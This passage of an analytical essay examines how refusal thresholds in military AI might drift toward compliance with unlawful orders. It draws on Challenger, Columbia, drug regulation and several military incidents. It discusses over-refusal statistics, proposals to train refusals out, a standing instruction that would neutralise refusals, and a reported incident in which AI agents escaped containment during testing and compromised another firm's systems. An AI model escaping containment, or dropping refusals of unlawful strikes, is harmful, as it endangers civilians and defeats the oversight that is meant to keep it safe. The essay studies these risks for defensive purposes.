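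Some of the results look arbitrary. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, answered 58.1% of the veterans' questions when it replied at once but only 16.6% when it reasoned first. On a second set of 1,047 AI-written questions, the version that replied at once answered just 13.9%. Command R+, from Cohere, answered 17.5% of the veterans' questions and 56.7% of the AI-written ones. A model's rates would probably vary less if it applied a consistent standard to military requests. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what a buyer would find today.

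FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that developers should build military models from the ground up and aim for zero refusals. They argue that soldiers need information quickly in dangerous situations and have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. They would keep many other safeguards and remove only the ones that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission. Their demand covers only "legitimate" queries, but they did not test whether a model can recognise an illegitimate one. When they prepared the machine-written questions, they filtered out requests for illegal activities. That was sensible in a test that counted every refusal as a failure, but it removed the only questions that could have revealed wrongful compliance.

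A system that must never wrongly refuse an order will also carry out some unlawful ones, unless it separates lawful from unlawful orders perfectly. Its threshold for refusal has to be at least as high as the highest probability of being unlawful that it assigns to any lawful order. If it rates a lawful strike near a hospital as 70% likely to be unlawful, it must also carry out every unlawful order that it rates at 70% or below. Developers can train or edit refusals out of a model, so a buyer who insists on a very low refusal rate can probably get it.

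A system that answered everything would top EdgeRunner's test. A buyer can't correct for this by comparing the published scores with those from Mavi and colleagues' test of wrongful compliance, because the two tests covered different models. Mavi and colleagues also used plainly unlawful prompts, which give little idea of how a system handles doubtful orders, where a change in the refusal threshold would matter most.

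Suppliers have their own reasons to record wrongful refusals and ignore wrongful compliance. Pullin and colleagues, who are lawyers, advised contractors to document cases in which a commercial model declines a query relevant to government work, so that they could later prove the technical limits they had faced. This is reasonable advice for a company worried about breaching a contract, but contractors who follow it will build up a file of refusals without a comparable file of unlawful requests that the model carried out.

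Competition could raise the threshold even if no developer changed a model. Suppose four suppliers offer systems with equally good judgment and thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. In a trial that uses only lawful requests, the system with the 40% threshold refuses least and wins the contract. Users' choices could have the same effect without a formal trial. Hegseth's strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models through GenAI.mil, and the strategy's funding rule favours whatever they use most. This selection would happen again with each new round of models.

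A system with better judgment could also win such a trial, and the buyer would not know the difference.

### Correction or drift

A rival explanation for this pressure is that many models do refuse far too much. An army whose model rejects most legitimate questions should want it corrected, whoever gets the blame. The requests for fewer refusals would then be evidence of a real defect, and premise 4 would not be needed to explain them.

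General-purpose models have good reason to be cautious with the public, because they usually have no reliable information about who is asking. Suppose one in five people who ask a public chatbot how to blast open a steel door means harm. A chatbot that refuses when the chance of harmful intent is above 10% should refuse. If only one in 200 army engineers who ask the same question on a secure network means harm, a system with the same threshold should answer. Refusals would fall sharply with no change in the threshold, because the system would be correctly taking into account who its users are.

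Many refusals also have nothing to do with the law of war. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to prioritise targets for drone strikes. A blanket refusal like this doesn't depend on whether a strike is lawful, so it covers unlawful strikes along with lawful ones. A military customer can't work with such a model, but removing the refusal also removes this accidental protection. To replace it, the developer has to teach the model to distinguish lawful strikes from unlawful ones.

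Correction can also turn into drift. Suppose the public version of a model behaves as if its threshold were 1%, and the right threshold for military use is 10%. Raising it to 10% corrects a fault. If complaints then lead the developer to raise it to 40%, the later changes do harm, but operators would welcome them as well as the correction. The developer cannot tell from complaints when to stop, since some will continue until the system refuses nothing.

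To tell the two apart, testers would need to measure both wrongful compliance and wrongful refusal in every version. They could write pairs of similarly worded orders that differ in one legally decisive fact, such as whether enemy troops are firing from the hospital or have left it. Military lawyers would decide beforehand which orders were lawful, and the developer would not see the test. If wrongful refusals fell and the system carried out no more unlawful orders than before, its judgment would have improved.

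If both numbers changed, the testers could compare the changes. When a wrongful compliance is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a change is worth making only if it avoids more than nine wrongful refusals for each wrongful compliance it adds. The move from 0.10 to 0.40 in the invented example avoids only four for each one. The retuned system in the earlier example of 10,000 orders avoids about 20, so by this standard its developer was right to retune it. But someone has to state the ratio in advance, or officials can later call any change a correction.

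A test made up largely of unlawful orders would also reveal small steps. In a test with 400 unlawful orders, each of the ten small steps from 10% to 30% in the earlier example would add about ten wrongful compliances, enough for testers to notice. Testers should use the same orders to compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one, because ten acceptable steps could add up to an unacceptable total. They should not rely on the share of refusals that turn out to be mistaken, because that share can fall whether the developer has improved the system's judgment or only raised its threshold.

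These tests would show whether a threshold had moved too far, but not whether blame had caused the move. To identify the cause, researchers would need to know who requested each change and what evidence they gave. They could also compare units whose commanders control the system prompt with units that must accept a central setting. If premise 4 is right, the commanders should choose lower thresholds than the procurers, at least where they expect real punishment for an unlawful strike. If they chose the same or higher thresholds, the more likely explanation would be poor models or a shared military view of the harm a refusal does. The 2026 documents record what officials wanted from suppliers, but contain no measurements that could settle this.

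## Normalization of deviance and whether it fits

Premise 5 of the argument from blame is that small increases in the refusal threshold accumulate because each one seems harmless. The best-known study of a similar process concerns NASA, which kept flying space shuttles with faulty seals until a seal failed and destroyed a shuttle. The case shows that competent people can loosen a limit step by step without noticing how far they have gone. But NASA's engineers were explaining away signs of danger, whereas a developer who raises a refusal threshold is usually responding to complaints that the system is too cautious.

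### What Vaughan meant

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had argued against launching in freezing weather, and managers had overruled them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how people at NASA repeatedly faced evidence that something was wrong and came to find it acceptable. In her account, the managers sincerely thought the launch was safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers weigh the gains from breaking a safety rule and decide to break it.

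"Deviance" here means a departure from how the design was supposed to perform, not a violation of the rules, which NASA's staff mostly followed. In Vaughan's account, each round began with a sign of possible danger. Officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The result then became the standard for the next round.

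### The O-ring record

Each booster was built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed each joint, with the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what happened when hot gas reached them.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
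| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a first ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests showed that the second ring might not seal once pressure bent the joint | Stopped classifying the joint as having a backup, then waived its own rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Gas had burned two more first rings | Accepted the damage, because a calculation put the worst case at 0.090 inches and a ring with a 0.095-inch cut had sealed in a laboratory |
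| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas had got past first rings | Called the condition "acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring had burned by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had burned too | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it six times in a row |

The 1984 decision shows the whole process of normalization. Engineers found an anomaly that the design did not allow for and calculated that it was tolerable by a margin of about 5%. The shuttle then flew safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and some burning became normal. A year later the damage was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, explained that the calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, and that a weak leak test had missed a bad seal. NASA responded by running the test at higher pressure.

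That remedy probably made the burning more common. The test blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, which let hot gas through. When NASA doubled the test pressure on one type of joint, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%, and it rose to 88% after NASA doubled the pressure again. Engineers at both organisations knew about the holes.

On the night before Challenger's launch, managers looked for a link between temperature and ring damage but considered only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no pattern. The full record did show one, with damage to the rings in the joints between segments on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above and on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C). By leaving out the flights without damage, which were the most informative, the managers made the same mistake as an analyst who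 reads only an override log.

Senior officials knew even less. Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis of the cold flight of January 1985, but the top-level review received a single page that did not mention temperature. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that dividing work among offices and summarising it for superiors is enough to obscure how serious a problem is, even when nobody hides anything. A refusal rate on an official's dashboard could have the same effect, because it would count refused supply requests and refused strikes together.

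The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which each safe turn makes the player bolder. The commission concluded that NASA accepted growing risk apparently because it had "got away with it last time". Vaughan thinks this misses how the evidence looked to the people making the decisions. *System Effects* describes three kinds of warning that failed to alarm anyone. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by several without. Others were weak, because they came from unusual conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. The rest had become routine, and engineers took their regularity as proof that they understood the machine.

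### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit its wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the written requirements explicitly prohibited debris from coming off the critical zone of the tank. Yet the shuttle needed more than 300 new tiles after the first flight in 1981, and the board found photographs of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had usable images. Staff came to treat the strikes as a maintenance job and called them "in-family", meaning within past experience.

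Before the flight that killed Columbia's crew, foam from one particular ramp, which shed some of the largest pieces, had come off on at least six flights. NASA noticed three of these losses in the 1980s and 1990s and classed each as an anomaly to be resolved before the next launch. Two more went unnoticed until the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had NASA review its old images. After the sixth, in October 2002, managers downgraded the problem to an "action" item and later postponed its deadline until after Columbia's last flight. The board compared NASA's past experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever larger departures from the design.

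Columbia looks like strong confirmation of Vaughan's theory, but the confirmation is not independent of her. She worked on the board's staff, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The facts about the foam don't depend on her, though, and NASA let the pattern recur after it had already lost one crew this way.

### Neighbouring ideas

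Several other theories describe safety limits that move, and each would fit a different history of a refusal threshold.

In 1997, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how people at work migrate toward the boundary of safe operation. They constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers press them to cut costs and they prefer less effort themselves, so over time these variations move them toward the point where accidents happen. This can happen without anyone seeing a warning and explaining it away. An operator who finds that rewording a request avoids a refusal is migrating in this sense.

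Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) extends the idea to whole systems of companies, regulators and suppliers. One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 and killed 88 people after a screw in its tail wore out. Over the years, the interval between lubrications of the screw had grown from a few hundred flight hours to about 2,550, and each increase looked reasonable compared with the one before. The interval is closer to a refusal threshold than the O-rings are, because it was a number in a maintenance plan.

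Scott Snook's "practical drift" is the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure. Snook, a former US Army officer, studied an April 1994 incident in which two American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Helicopter crews, fighter pilots and the controllers in a radar aircraft had each adapted the rules to suit their own work. The fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft in the area before they had swept it, but the helicopters were already there. With military AI, headquarters might believe that every unit uses the tested system prompt while several units have rewritten theirs.

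Finally, an authority can openly decide to accept more risk. It may be wrong, but it knows what it has chosen.

| Explanation | What records of a rising refusal threshold would contain |
|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Cases where the system helped with an unlawful order, each followed by a finding that the risk was acceptable |
| Rasmussen's migration | Many small changes that saved time, with little discussion of danger |
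| Dekker's drift into failure | Separate approvals by developer, buyer and testers, each compared only with the last |
| Snook's practical drift | One setting on paper and different ones in the units |
| Open decision | A signed document stating the new limit and the reason for it |

These can overlap. Dekker's theory in particular shares so much with Vaughan's that the same case could illustrate both.

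### One error traded for the other

Vaughan's account is mostly about launches that should not have happened. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist Larry Heimann (1993) also considered launches that NASA should have made but did not. He built a theory of reliability that covers both errors and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. He argued that the agency had become more willing to risk a bad launch to avoid delaying a good one.

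An organisation can trade one kind of error for the other by changing who has to approve. Suppose two reviewers, whose mistakes are independent, each wrongly approve 10% of unsafe launches and wrongly block 10% of safe ones. If both must approve, only 1% of unsafe launches go ahead, but 19% of safe ones are blocked. If either can approve alone, 19% of unsafe launches go ahead and 1% of safe ones are blocked.

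A military AI whose refusal is final works like the first arrangement, in which the officer and the AI each have a veto. If the officer can override the AI, only the officer's judgment decides, though a refusal may prompt the officer to reconsider. A military could therefore move toward compliance by making overrides quicker, without changing the refusal threshold, and a test of the AI alone would miss this. The arithmetic also assumes that the officer and the AI make mistakes independently, which is unrealistic if they share an outdated target list.

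### A threshold that moves one complaint at a time

Suppose a targeting assistant refuses any order that seems more than 10% likely to be unlawful. Officers complain that it blocks lawful strikes near hospitals, and they are right. The developer raises the threshold to 12%. Over the next three months, complaints fall and nobody reports an unlawful strike. At the quarterly review, the developer judges the change a success and makes 12% the baseline for judging the next version. After new complaints, the developer raises the threshold to 14%. After ten rounds, or two and a half years, it is 30%. Under the invented figures used earlier, the system now carries out seven of every 20 unlawful orders instead of two, although the developer has never compared 30% with 10% in any review.

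This sequence has much of Vaughan's mechanism, including the formal review, the clean record taken as proof and the moving baseline, but it lacks the sign of danger. A burnt O-ring was evidence that the joint was closer to failing than engineers had thought, whereas a complaint about a refusal is evidence that the system is stricter than its users want, which is sometimes a good reason to loosen it. The sequence is closer to Rasmussen's migration, driven in this case by convenience.

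The shift toward compliance would become normalization of deviance if people saw the system comply wrongly and got used to it. A military lawyer might notice that the assistant has planned a strike on a working ambulance station, and cancel it. The developer could treat this as a near miss and lower the refusal threshold, or it could reason that the safeguards worked because the lawyer caught the error. NASA reasoned this way about the second O-ring, even after it had classified the joint as having no reliable backup. When the joint bent, it strained the first ring and also opened the gap that the second was supposed to close. If a developer's reviews began to list cancelled unlawful strikes as expected events, Vaughan's term would fit exactly.

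### How little a clean record proves

The sequence depends on treating months without a known unlawful act as evidence of safety. The statistical rule of three shows how weak that evidence can be. If something fails with probability *r* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. A run of *n* successes is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*.

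Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Vaughan notes that the presidential commission thought this record helped convince NASA's leaders that the shuttle was ready for routine service. By the rule of three, the record was compatible with a loss rate as high as one flight in eight. The 87 successful flights between the two accidents were compatible with a rate as high as about one in 29.

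Only unlawful orders test whether the assistant refuses when it should, and they are rare. Suppose the assistant handles 3,000 orders in a quarter without a known unlawful act. An official might divide 3 by 3,000 and report that at most one order in 1,000 leads to an unlawful act. But if one order in 100 is unlawful, the assistant received only 30 unlawful orders, and the same result is compatible with it carrying out about 10% of them.

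Even that assumes investigators discover every unlawful act. If they discover one in ten, a quarter with no known violations is compatible with a system that carried out up to 95% of the unlawful orders it received, so the official would have learned almost nothing about how well it refuses them.

A quarter with no known unlawful acts is some evidence that a system is safe. With the same 30 orders and the same one-in-ten chance of discovery, a system that carries out 10% of unlawful orders has a 74% chance of producing such a record, and a system that carries out 30% has a 40% chance. The safer system is therefore more likely to produce a clean record, but less than twice as likely. An official who already had good reason to trust the system could reasonably become a little more confident. By comparison, if testers gave the system 300 varied unlawful orders and it carried out none, the rule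 of three would put its rate of compliance with similar orders below about 1%.

The rule also depends on future trials resembling past ones. Most shuttle flights had launched in mild weather, so they provided little evidence about a launch near freezing. A military AI might spend a year answering questions about supplies and training and then, in the first week of a war, help plan hundreds of strikes a day. The peacetime year would provide very little evidence about its threshold for refusing in that week.

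### When the change is an order

Vaughan's theory of normalization of deviance is about people who don't realise that their standard has changed, so it explains very little about an official who announces the change. An order from senior leaders to remove limits is a policy decision, and calling it drift hides who is responsible. Critics can argue with Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 because it has an author and a date.

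Yet NASA officials also signed and dated a waiver each time they accepted more damage to the O-rings, and Mulloy told the commission that he had imposed the constraint on launches and waived it. A signed decision is therefore open only if the person signing knows how large the change is. Hegseth's memorandum gives no figure for refusals, so if a threshold rose under it, policy might explain why, and drift might explain how far it rose.

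### New models and old baselines

The shuttle flew with essentially the same joint each time, whereas developers replace their models every few months. A new model can be stricter or looser than the last for reasons unrelated to military complaints. In tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, for example, OpenAI's GPT 4.1 answered 12.5% of the veterans' questions and its later GPT 5.2 answered 4.2%. Amazon's Nova Lite answered 4.5% and its successor 1.8%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 42.4%.

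None of these successors was more compliant than the model before it, which counts against a steady drift toward compliance. But the test used commercial models rather than the versions that companies make for armed forces, and it included no unlawful orders. The results do show that a new model's refusal threshold can differ from its predecessor's.

Buyers could still turn random changes into a trend. Suppose each new release is equally likely to move the threshold up or down by two points, and the buyer accepts the looser releases and sends back the stricter ones because users complain. After ten releases, the threshold will have risen by about ten points on average, even though the developer never aimed for this. This is selection rather than normalization, and it can happen without anyone misjudging a warning. A buyer who rejected releases for wrongful compliance as readily as for wrongful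 refusal would prevent the trend.

### A standard to depart from

A harder objection is that, if no one wrote down the original refusal threshold, there may be no standard for a later one to deviate from. NASA's engineers at first expected that no gas would reach the O-rings, and they had a written rule that the tank should shed no debris. The law of armed conflict provides a standard for judging each act of compliance, but none for a machine's refusal threshold or for the share of unlawful orders it is allowed to miss.

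Barkett and colleagues see the same problem across AI development. Without a mature standard, they argue, common practice becomes the baseline, and conduct that would otherwise count as deviant "simply become[s] the standard". The lack of a standard makes gradual loosening easier, because critics have no document to point to. It also makes Vaughan's term less accurate, because she was explaining how people stopped noticing a departure from expectations they had once held. A developer with an internal target, such as refusing at least 95% of a fixed set of unlawful orders, would have a standard in her sense. Lowering that target to 90% because the last version scored 91% and nobody was hurt would be a clear example of normalization of deviance.

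### The Minuteman codes

Operators sometimes defeat a safeguard outright. The most famous alleged example comes from the nuclear forces, which face the always/never dilemma. Bruce Blair, who had served on Minuteman missile launch crews in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command had set the codes on the missiles' electronic locks to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. According to Blair, the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might stop an authorised one. He remembered that the crews' checklist included making sure the dials were set to zero.

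The Air Force denied this, telling Congress in 2014 that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. No public document settles the matter. Blair had first-hand experience but was writing about 30 years later, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story.

If Blair was right, the case supports the idea that a military will resist a safeguard that might block a valid order. It would still be a poor example of normalization of deviance, because someone would have chosen the zeros deliberately, in a single step, while political leaders believed that the locks worked. The equivalent for an AI system would be a standing instruction to treat every order as already approved by a lawyer. The model would keep its refusal training, and the paperwork would still list it, but the training would rarely block an order.

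### Vaughan's idea in AI, and the missing record

Writers on AI have started to use the term. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied it to companies that let AI agents act on untrusted text, arguing that these companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Barkett and colleagues apply it to AI developers in general. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening independent oversight. They argue that all four also operate in AI companies.

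Each has a plausible counterpart in military refusals. Hegseth's usage targets create pressure to produce, a quarter without known harm gives false assurance, classified networks keep developers from seeing what their models do, and the Pentagon has cut the staff who look for civilian deaths. These conditions do not show that normalization has occurred. Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it, and that it would also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. One of their most concrete examples is an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during testing and compromised another company's systems. The incident shows that a safeguard failed, but it does not by itself show that OpenAI had relaxed the safeguard beforehand.

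They do suggest a way to tell learning from normalization of deviance. An organisation that is learning would change its rules when new safety information arrives, whereas one that is normalizing deviance would loosen them after competitive events, such as a rival's release. Similarly, raising a refusal threshold after tests on both lawful and unlawful orders would suggest learning, while raising it after a burst of complaints or a contract renewal would suggest drift.

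Nobody can make this comparison from public evidence, because no published record tracks the refusal threshold of any military AI system over time. FitzGerald and colleagues tested models at only one point in time. Combining results from different tests would not fill the gap. DeepSeek R1 refused about 26% of the veterans' questions but only 1.3% of those in *ARMOR 2025*, and that difference reflects the choice of questions far more than any change in the model. The Pentagon may already have part of such a record from its own tests of new Claude models, but it has not published one.

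## When visible harm makes institutions more cautious

There is no public record of how military AI's refusal thresholds have moved, so the next best evidence comes from older institutions that can also err in two directions. Some of them became more cautious, which is a problem for the argument from blame. A critic can accept the argument's first premise, about which error leaves visible harm, and still predict the opposite drift. The critic would say that officials fear the error that causes deaths and headlines, so they will refuse too much and accept losses that nobody can identify.

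### Drug approval

The standard example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug. It can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a good one from patients. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* describes the first error as highly visible, because it exposes regulators to congressional investigations and attacks from the media and patient groups. A patient who dies waiting for a good drug usually never learns that it existed. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said he could find no case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug.

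If approving a bad drug is nine times as bad as blocking a good one, the threshold formula implies that the FDA should block any drug with more than a 10% chance of being bad. A self-interested official who gives full weight to the harm from approving a bad drug, but only a third of the proper weight to the harm from blocking a good one, would block any drug with more than about a 4% chance.

Congress made drug approval much harder in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the US market and became a national hero. Refusals are rarely vindicated so clearly, but in this case Americans could see what had happened in countries that approved the drug.

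The new law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the years before and after it and found that the number of new drugs based on a compound nobody had sold before fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70. He argued that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a similar fall in innovative drugs, from 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s. It also cites a rise in the cost of developing a drug to 10 or 20 times its earlier level by 1976.

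Critics replied that a law against useless drugs should reduce the number of new drugs, and that introductions also fell in other countries. Peltzman's figures weaken the first objection. Products other than new compounds, mostly new combinations of known ingredients, fell 68%, from 298 a year to 94, but new compounds, the more promising group, fell almost as much, by 62%. The second objection is harder to answer, and it means the law probably caused only part of the fall. Another essay from the Cato Institute says that policy experts gave studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly reception", so even a numerical estimate of a counterfactual loss may not move people much.

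The political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes the FDA's caution more to its reputation than to its officials' fear. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he says this reputation is compelling because the public believes the agency has kept them safe and generally "gets it right". A bad approval would damage this belief, and with it the agency's authority over a powerful industry. A critic of Carpenter in Overcoming Bias' *Regulator Status* thinks the FDA's reputation is based on scientific prestige, not on balancing harms against costs. If so, the FDA could be far too strict and still keep its reputation.

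The FDA has also moved toward faster approval. AIDS patients protested against slow approvals in the late 1980s and made the victims of delay visible. A 1992 law then let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review deadlines. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter traces flaws in drug review to legislation of this kind, which tried to balance safety with speed, rather than to greedy companies or inept officials. He and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than others, though FDA staff disputed the analysis. In 2020, when thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 every day, regulators cleared vaccines in record time. The economist Casey Mulligan estimates in *Peltzman Revisited* that speeding up approval had unprecedented net benefits.

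Drug companies learn of rejections just as surely as operators learn of refusals, and they complain at least as loudly. But a company whose drug the FDA rejects has no other US regulator to apply to, whereas an armed force that dislikes a model's refusals can buy another model. The developer therefore has much more reason than the FDA to listen to complaints. The 1992 law narrowed this difference slightly by making the FDA partly dependent on fees from the companies it judges.

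### Air strikes in Afghanistan

International forces in Afghanistan caused 828 civilian deaths in 2008, 39% of the year's total, according to War on the Rocks. In May 2009, US aircraft bombed the village of Garani. The Afghan government counted about 140 civilian deaths, while US forces put the total at less than half that. *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said civilian casualties were doing the United States "an enormous harm" in Afghanistan.

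On 2 July General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the international force, issued a tactical directive that sharply limited air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops could still call for such a strike in self-defence if they had no other option. Garamone (2009), in *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*, notes that the directive also covered searches of Afghan homes and respect for religious sites.

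Within two months, a spokesman for the force told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that, by the force's own estimate, aircraft now fired in support of ground troops in about 10% of major clashes, down from between 30% and 40%. The United Nations attributed 828 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. The number of civilians killed by insurgents rose each year over the same period, so a decline in fighting does not explain the fall.

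The directive did not prevent every disaster. In September 2009, six years before the attack on the Kunduz hospital, an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near the city killed dozens of civilians. Type Investigations (2013) reports that a study for the military by Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis found such directives less effective than their writers had hoped.

McChrystal's reason for restraint was mainly military: he warned that his forces could win battles but lose the war by turning the population against them. Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* describes Air Force-funded research that supports this. After an average incident, in which the international force killed or wounded two civilians, a district had six more violent clashes over the next six weeks than otherwise similar districts. The researchers could not assign incidents at random, and fighting may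 already have been increasing in the districts where civilians were hit. But if the estimate is roughly right, a commander who ignored Afghan deaths would soon have lost more American troops.

*From Principle to Practice* finds that the US military seriously tried to reduce the risk to civilians from air strikes only when its doctrine called for winning the population's support. Foreign deaths had been visible all along, and years of pressure from humanitarian groups had little immediate effect. Commanders acted once the deaths threatened the mission.

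Many soldiers complained that the restrictions led to American deaths. The best-known case is an ambush at Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan, on 8 September 2009. US trainers and Afghan troops called repeatedly for artillery and air support, but headquarters refused or delayed most of it, and five Americans died. An early press report blamed the new rules, but military investigators held negligent officers in the headquarters responsible for these wrongful refusals, not whoever wrote the directive. Two of the officers received reprimands.

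General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in the summer of 2010 and issued a revised directive that August. He kept the demand to protect civilians, stressed the right of self-defence, and forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions without his approval. Evidently some had been adding a safety margin to a rule that already had one. If three levels of command each block one in ten of the permissible requests that reach it, troops lose 27% of the air support the rule allows, even though nobody chose that figure. A military could drift toward refusal in this way, just as it could drift toward compliance.

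### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that can fire at aircraft and missiles automatically. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew. The Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the jet's identification equipment had failed and that the battery's crew had followed procedure. Two days later a Patriot locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery without hurting anyone. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

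US commanders then barred Patriot crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. The system was otherwise doing its job. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defence, called its performance against missiles a "substantial success". A crew that must approve each shot has less time to stop a real missile, but commanders accepted that risk within two weeks of the first deaths. The U.S. Army (2004) described changes to hardware, software and tactics that might reduce both mistaken shots and missed missiles.

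The Pentagon had known about the fault for years. CBS News found a 1996 Pentagon report that described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests of the Patriot, meaning that it often targeted friendly aircraft. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix this. Simulated deaths had changed little, but the rules changed almost at once after three airmen died and an ally and the US Navy demanded answers.

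### Stark and Vincennes

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The U.S. Navy investigation, completed the following month, found that the officers on watch had tracked the aircraft and assumed it would fly past harmlessly. Two weapons posts were empty, the ship's last-ditch defensive gun was on standby, and the crew never fired.

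On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the same waters, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had under five minutes to decide while also fighting Iranian gunboats.

Good documentary evidence shows that the attack on the Stark changed the instructions in force when Vincennes shot down the Iran Air flight. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, wrote that commanders received revised rules of engagement "as a result of the STARK incident". Under those rules, commanders did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their crews. In Weapons and Warfare's account, the rules officially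 stayed the same, but Crowe urged captains to interpret "hostile intent" more broadly. In both accounts, captains heard that they should be readier to fire. About ten weeks before Vincennes fired, an admiral told Stars and Stripes (1988) that reluctance to shoot was a greater problem than a trigger-happy commander.

It is much less certain that the memory of Stark made Rogers fire. US forces had fought a sea battle with Iran that April, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the July holiday weekend. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, adds that Rogers was unusually aggressive and had followed the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders. A sailor on Vincennes reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The investigation suggested that, under stress, he had seen what he expected to see.

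David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and correctly judged it to be an airliner. He operated under the same revised rules, also in the aftermath of the attack on USS Stark. The rules therefore left room for a captain to hold fire, though they probably made firing easier to justify.

The two captains were treated very differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, received a reprimand and asked to retire, and that the officer in charge of its weapons that night resigned. The investigator of the airliner's loss recommended no discipline for Rogers, and Crowe wrote that Iran bore the principal responsibility. Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. Another released copy of the report, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the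 Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes an order from the defence secretary to withdraw the censure of an unnamed officer.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the Navy punished Brindel for having an unready ship, whereas Rogers had a ready ship but bad information. Even so, a captain in the Gulf could hardly miss that holding fire had ended Brindel's career, while Rogers had kept his after shooting down an airliner.

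The military did make one correction toward caution. The head of Central Command ordered a change to a local directive that had told ships to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The label worked like a threshold, since any doubt about an aircraft counted as a reason to treat it as hostile.

### The civilian harm plan

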